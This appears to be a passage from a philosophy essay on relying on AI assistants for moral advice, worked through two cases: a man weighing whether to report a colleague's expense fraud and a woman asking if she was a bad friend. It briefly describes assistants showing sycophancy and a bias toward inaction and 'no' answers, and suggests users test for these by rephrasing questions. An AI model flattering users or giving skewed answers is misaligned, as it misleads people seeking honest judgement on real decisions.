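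At present it isn't, partly because the assistant has only his account, and he may have the dates wrong. He can accept the conditional claim that Lena deserves blame if she knowingly charged for journeys she didn't make and had no excuse, because he can see for himself why that is true. He can also use the assistant's suggestions about what to find out, such as whether Lena travelled to an evening meeting or whether the charity's rules require him to report any suspicion.

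The biases that Cheung and colleagues found are a particular problem for Amir, because a preference for inaction and a preference for "no" both make an AI more likely to answer "no" to "Should I report her?" He should start a new conversation and ask, "Should I keep quiet about this?" If the answer is "no" both times, the replies contradict each other and he should disregard them. He could also remove details that shouldn't matter, such as Lena's unpopularity in the office, and see whether the advice changes.

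Amir has to make the decision himself. Even if Lena deserves blame, it may be better to speak to her first, and he should be able to explain his decision to her. An optimist like McShane would not object in principle to his believing the assistant, but would expect him to have the usual grounds for trusting a source, which he lacks. Hills would object even if the assistant were always right, because Amir wouldn't understand why he ought to report Lena. This disagreement makes little practical difference to Amir now, but it would matter if assistants proved to be better moral judges than their users.

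### "Was I a bad friend?"

Nora stopped answering Beth's calls for two months during Beth's divorce because she found them exhausting. Now she asks an AI assistant whether she was a bad friend. Nguyen thinks most people have a "blurry spot" about themselves, meaning they can see their own faults to some extent but not reliably. He describes someone who feels hurt by something his spouse said, wonders if he is being oversensitive, and calls a perceptive friend to check. An outside opinion could help Nora for the same reason.

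But Nora should trust the assistant's reassurance less than its criticism. Nguyen observes that when somebody tells him he has been rude, he can check his behaviour against the standards of rudeness and see that they are right. When somebody tells him he has done nothing wrong, he has to trust that they would have noticed if he had. If the assistant points out that Nora could have sent Beth a short message explaining that she needed a break, Nora can judge that criticism for herself. If it says that she was only protecting her own wellbeing, she has little reason to be reassured. A sycophantic assistant would say the same, and one that tends to answer "no" would be more likely to say it. She could check for that tendency by asking whether she was a good friend and comparing the replies.

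An assistant can also be too harsh. If Nora's message is full of self-reproach, a sycophantic assistant may agree with it, so she should check any criticism against what happened.

Human friends have an advantage over an AI assistant even if they are no wiser. Nguyen says that people with good friends can take some comfort from their silence, because such friends would speak up if they saw something wrong. Nora can't take the same comfort from an assistant's silence if it hears about the calls only when she mentions them.

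An optimist would let Nora believe a perceptive friend who told her she had let Beth down, even if she couldn't yet see it herself. Crisp would think it regrettable if she had to rely on the friend's judgement, but could agree that the friend's remark might help her see it for herself. Neither the friend nor the assistant can tell her how the two months of silence affected Beth, so she will have to ask Beth.
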